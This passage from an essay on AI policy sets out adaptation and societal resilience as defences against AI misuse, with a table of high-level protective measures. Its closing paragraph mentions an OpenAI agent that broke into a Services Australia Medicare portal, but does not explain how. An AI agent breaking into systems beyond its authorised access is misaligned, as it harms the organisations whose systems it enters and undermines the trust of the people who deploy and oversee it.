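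Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have. They sort the measures by when each takes effect. Their own example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and steal a company's secrets. The last column applies this scheme to the biological weapon in the opening example.

| Type of measure | Stolen company secrets | Biological weapon |
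|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier | Hide staff contact details | Check orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence, which stops the use from causing harm | Train staff to recognise fake emails | Use masks and ventilation to limit infection |
| Remedy, which limits the damage afterwards | Plant false documents among the real ones | Keep hospital beds and treatments ready |

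If the DNA checks stopped half of all attacks, masks and ventilation prevented 60% of the infections from the rest, and treatment halved the deaths among people still infected, expected deaths would fall to 10% of the original figure (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). These measures work whichever model the attacker used, including one downloaded years ago. They also let biologists keep using models that a developer might otherwise restrict.

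Work on the models is still necessary even if society adapts. Some harms have no adequate remedy, and people may not have time to prepare if a new ability spreads within weeks. Many defences, such as programs that detect AI-generated content, are themselves technical projects. Adaptation also shifts costs from the developer, which pays for its own safeguards, to the hospitals, employers and taxpayers that would pay for most of the measures in the table. Whether the developer should contribute is a political question.

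### The argument for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep making such adjustments. This resilience is close to what Guston meant by a capacity spread through society. Großmann reaches a similar conclusion because he expects many harms to come from interactions that nobody can predict. If AI agents flooded a government office with applications, for example, he would want the developer and the office to work out a response together. He also wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and responsible for what the agents do.

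In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend existing institutions as they are. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They conclude that governments should reform institutions now.

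Their argument is persuasive for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic program, train its staff and change its routines before the program affects many patients, and regulators can learn during that time. But Großmann adds that institutions adapt to new incentives as well as new dangers. A hospital might respond to a cheap program by cutting the staff who would have noticed its mistakes.

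The argument is weaker when an AI system can harm victims that have not adopted it. Services Australia had not bought or installed the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal, so the slow pace of organisational change gave it no protection. A more resilient agency might have defended its portal better, which would have helped against any company's agent, but OpenAI's engineers would still have had to find out why their agent broke in.
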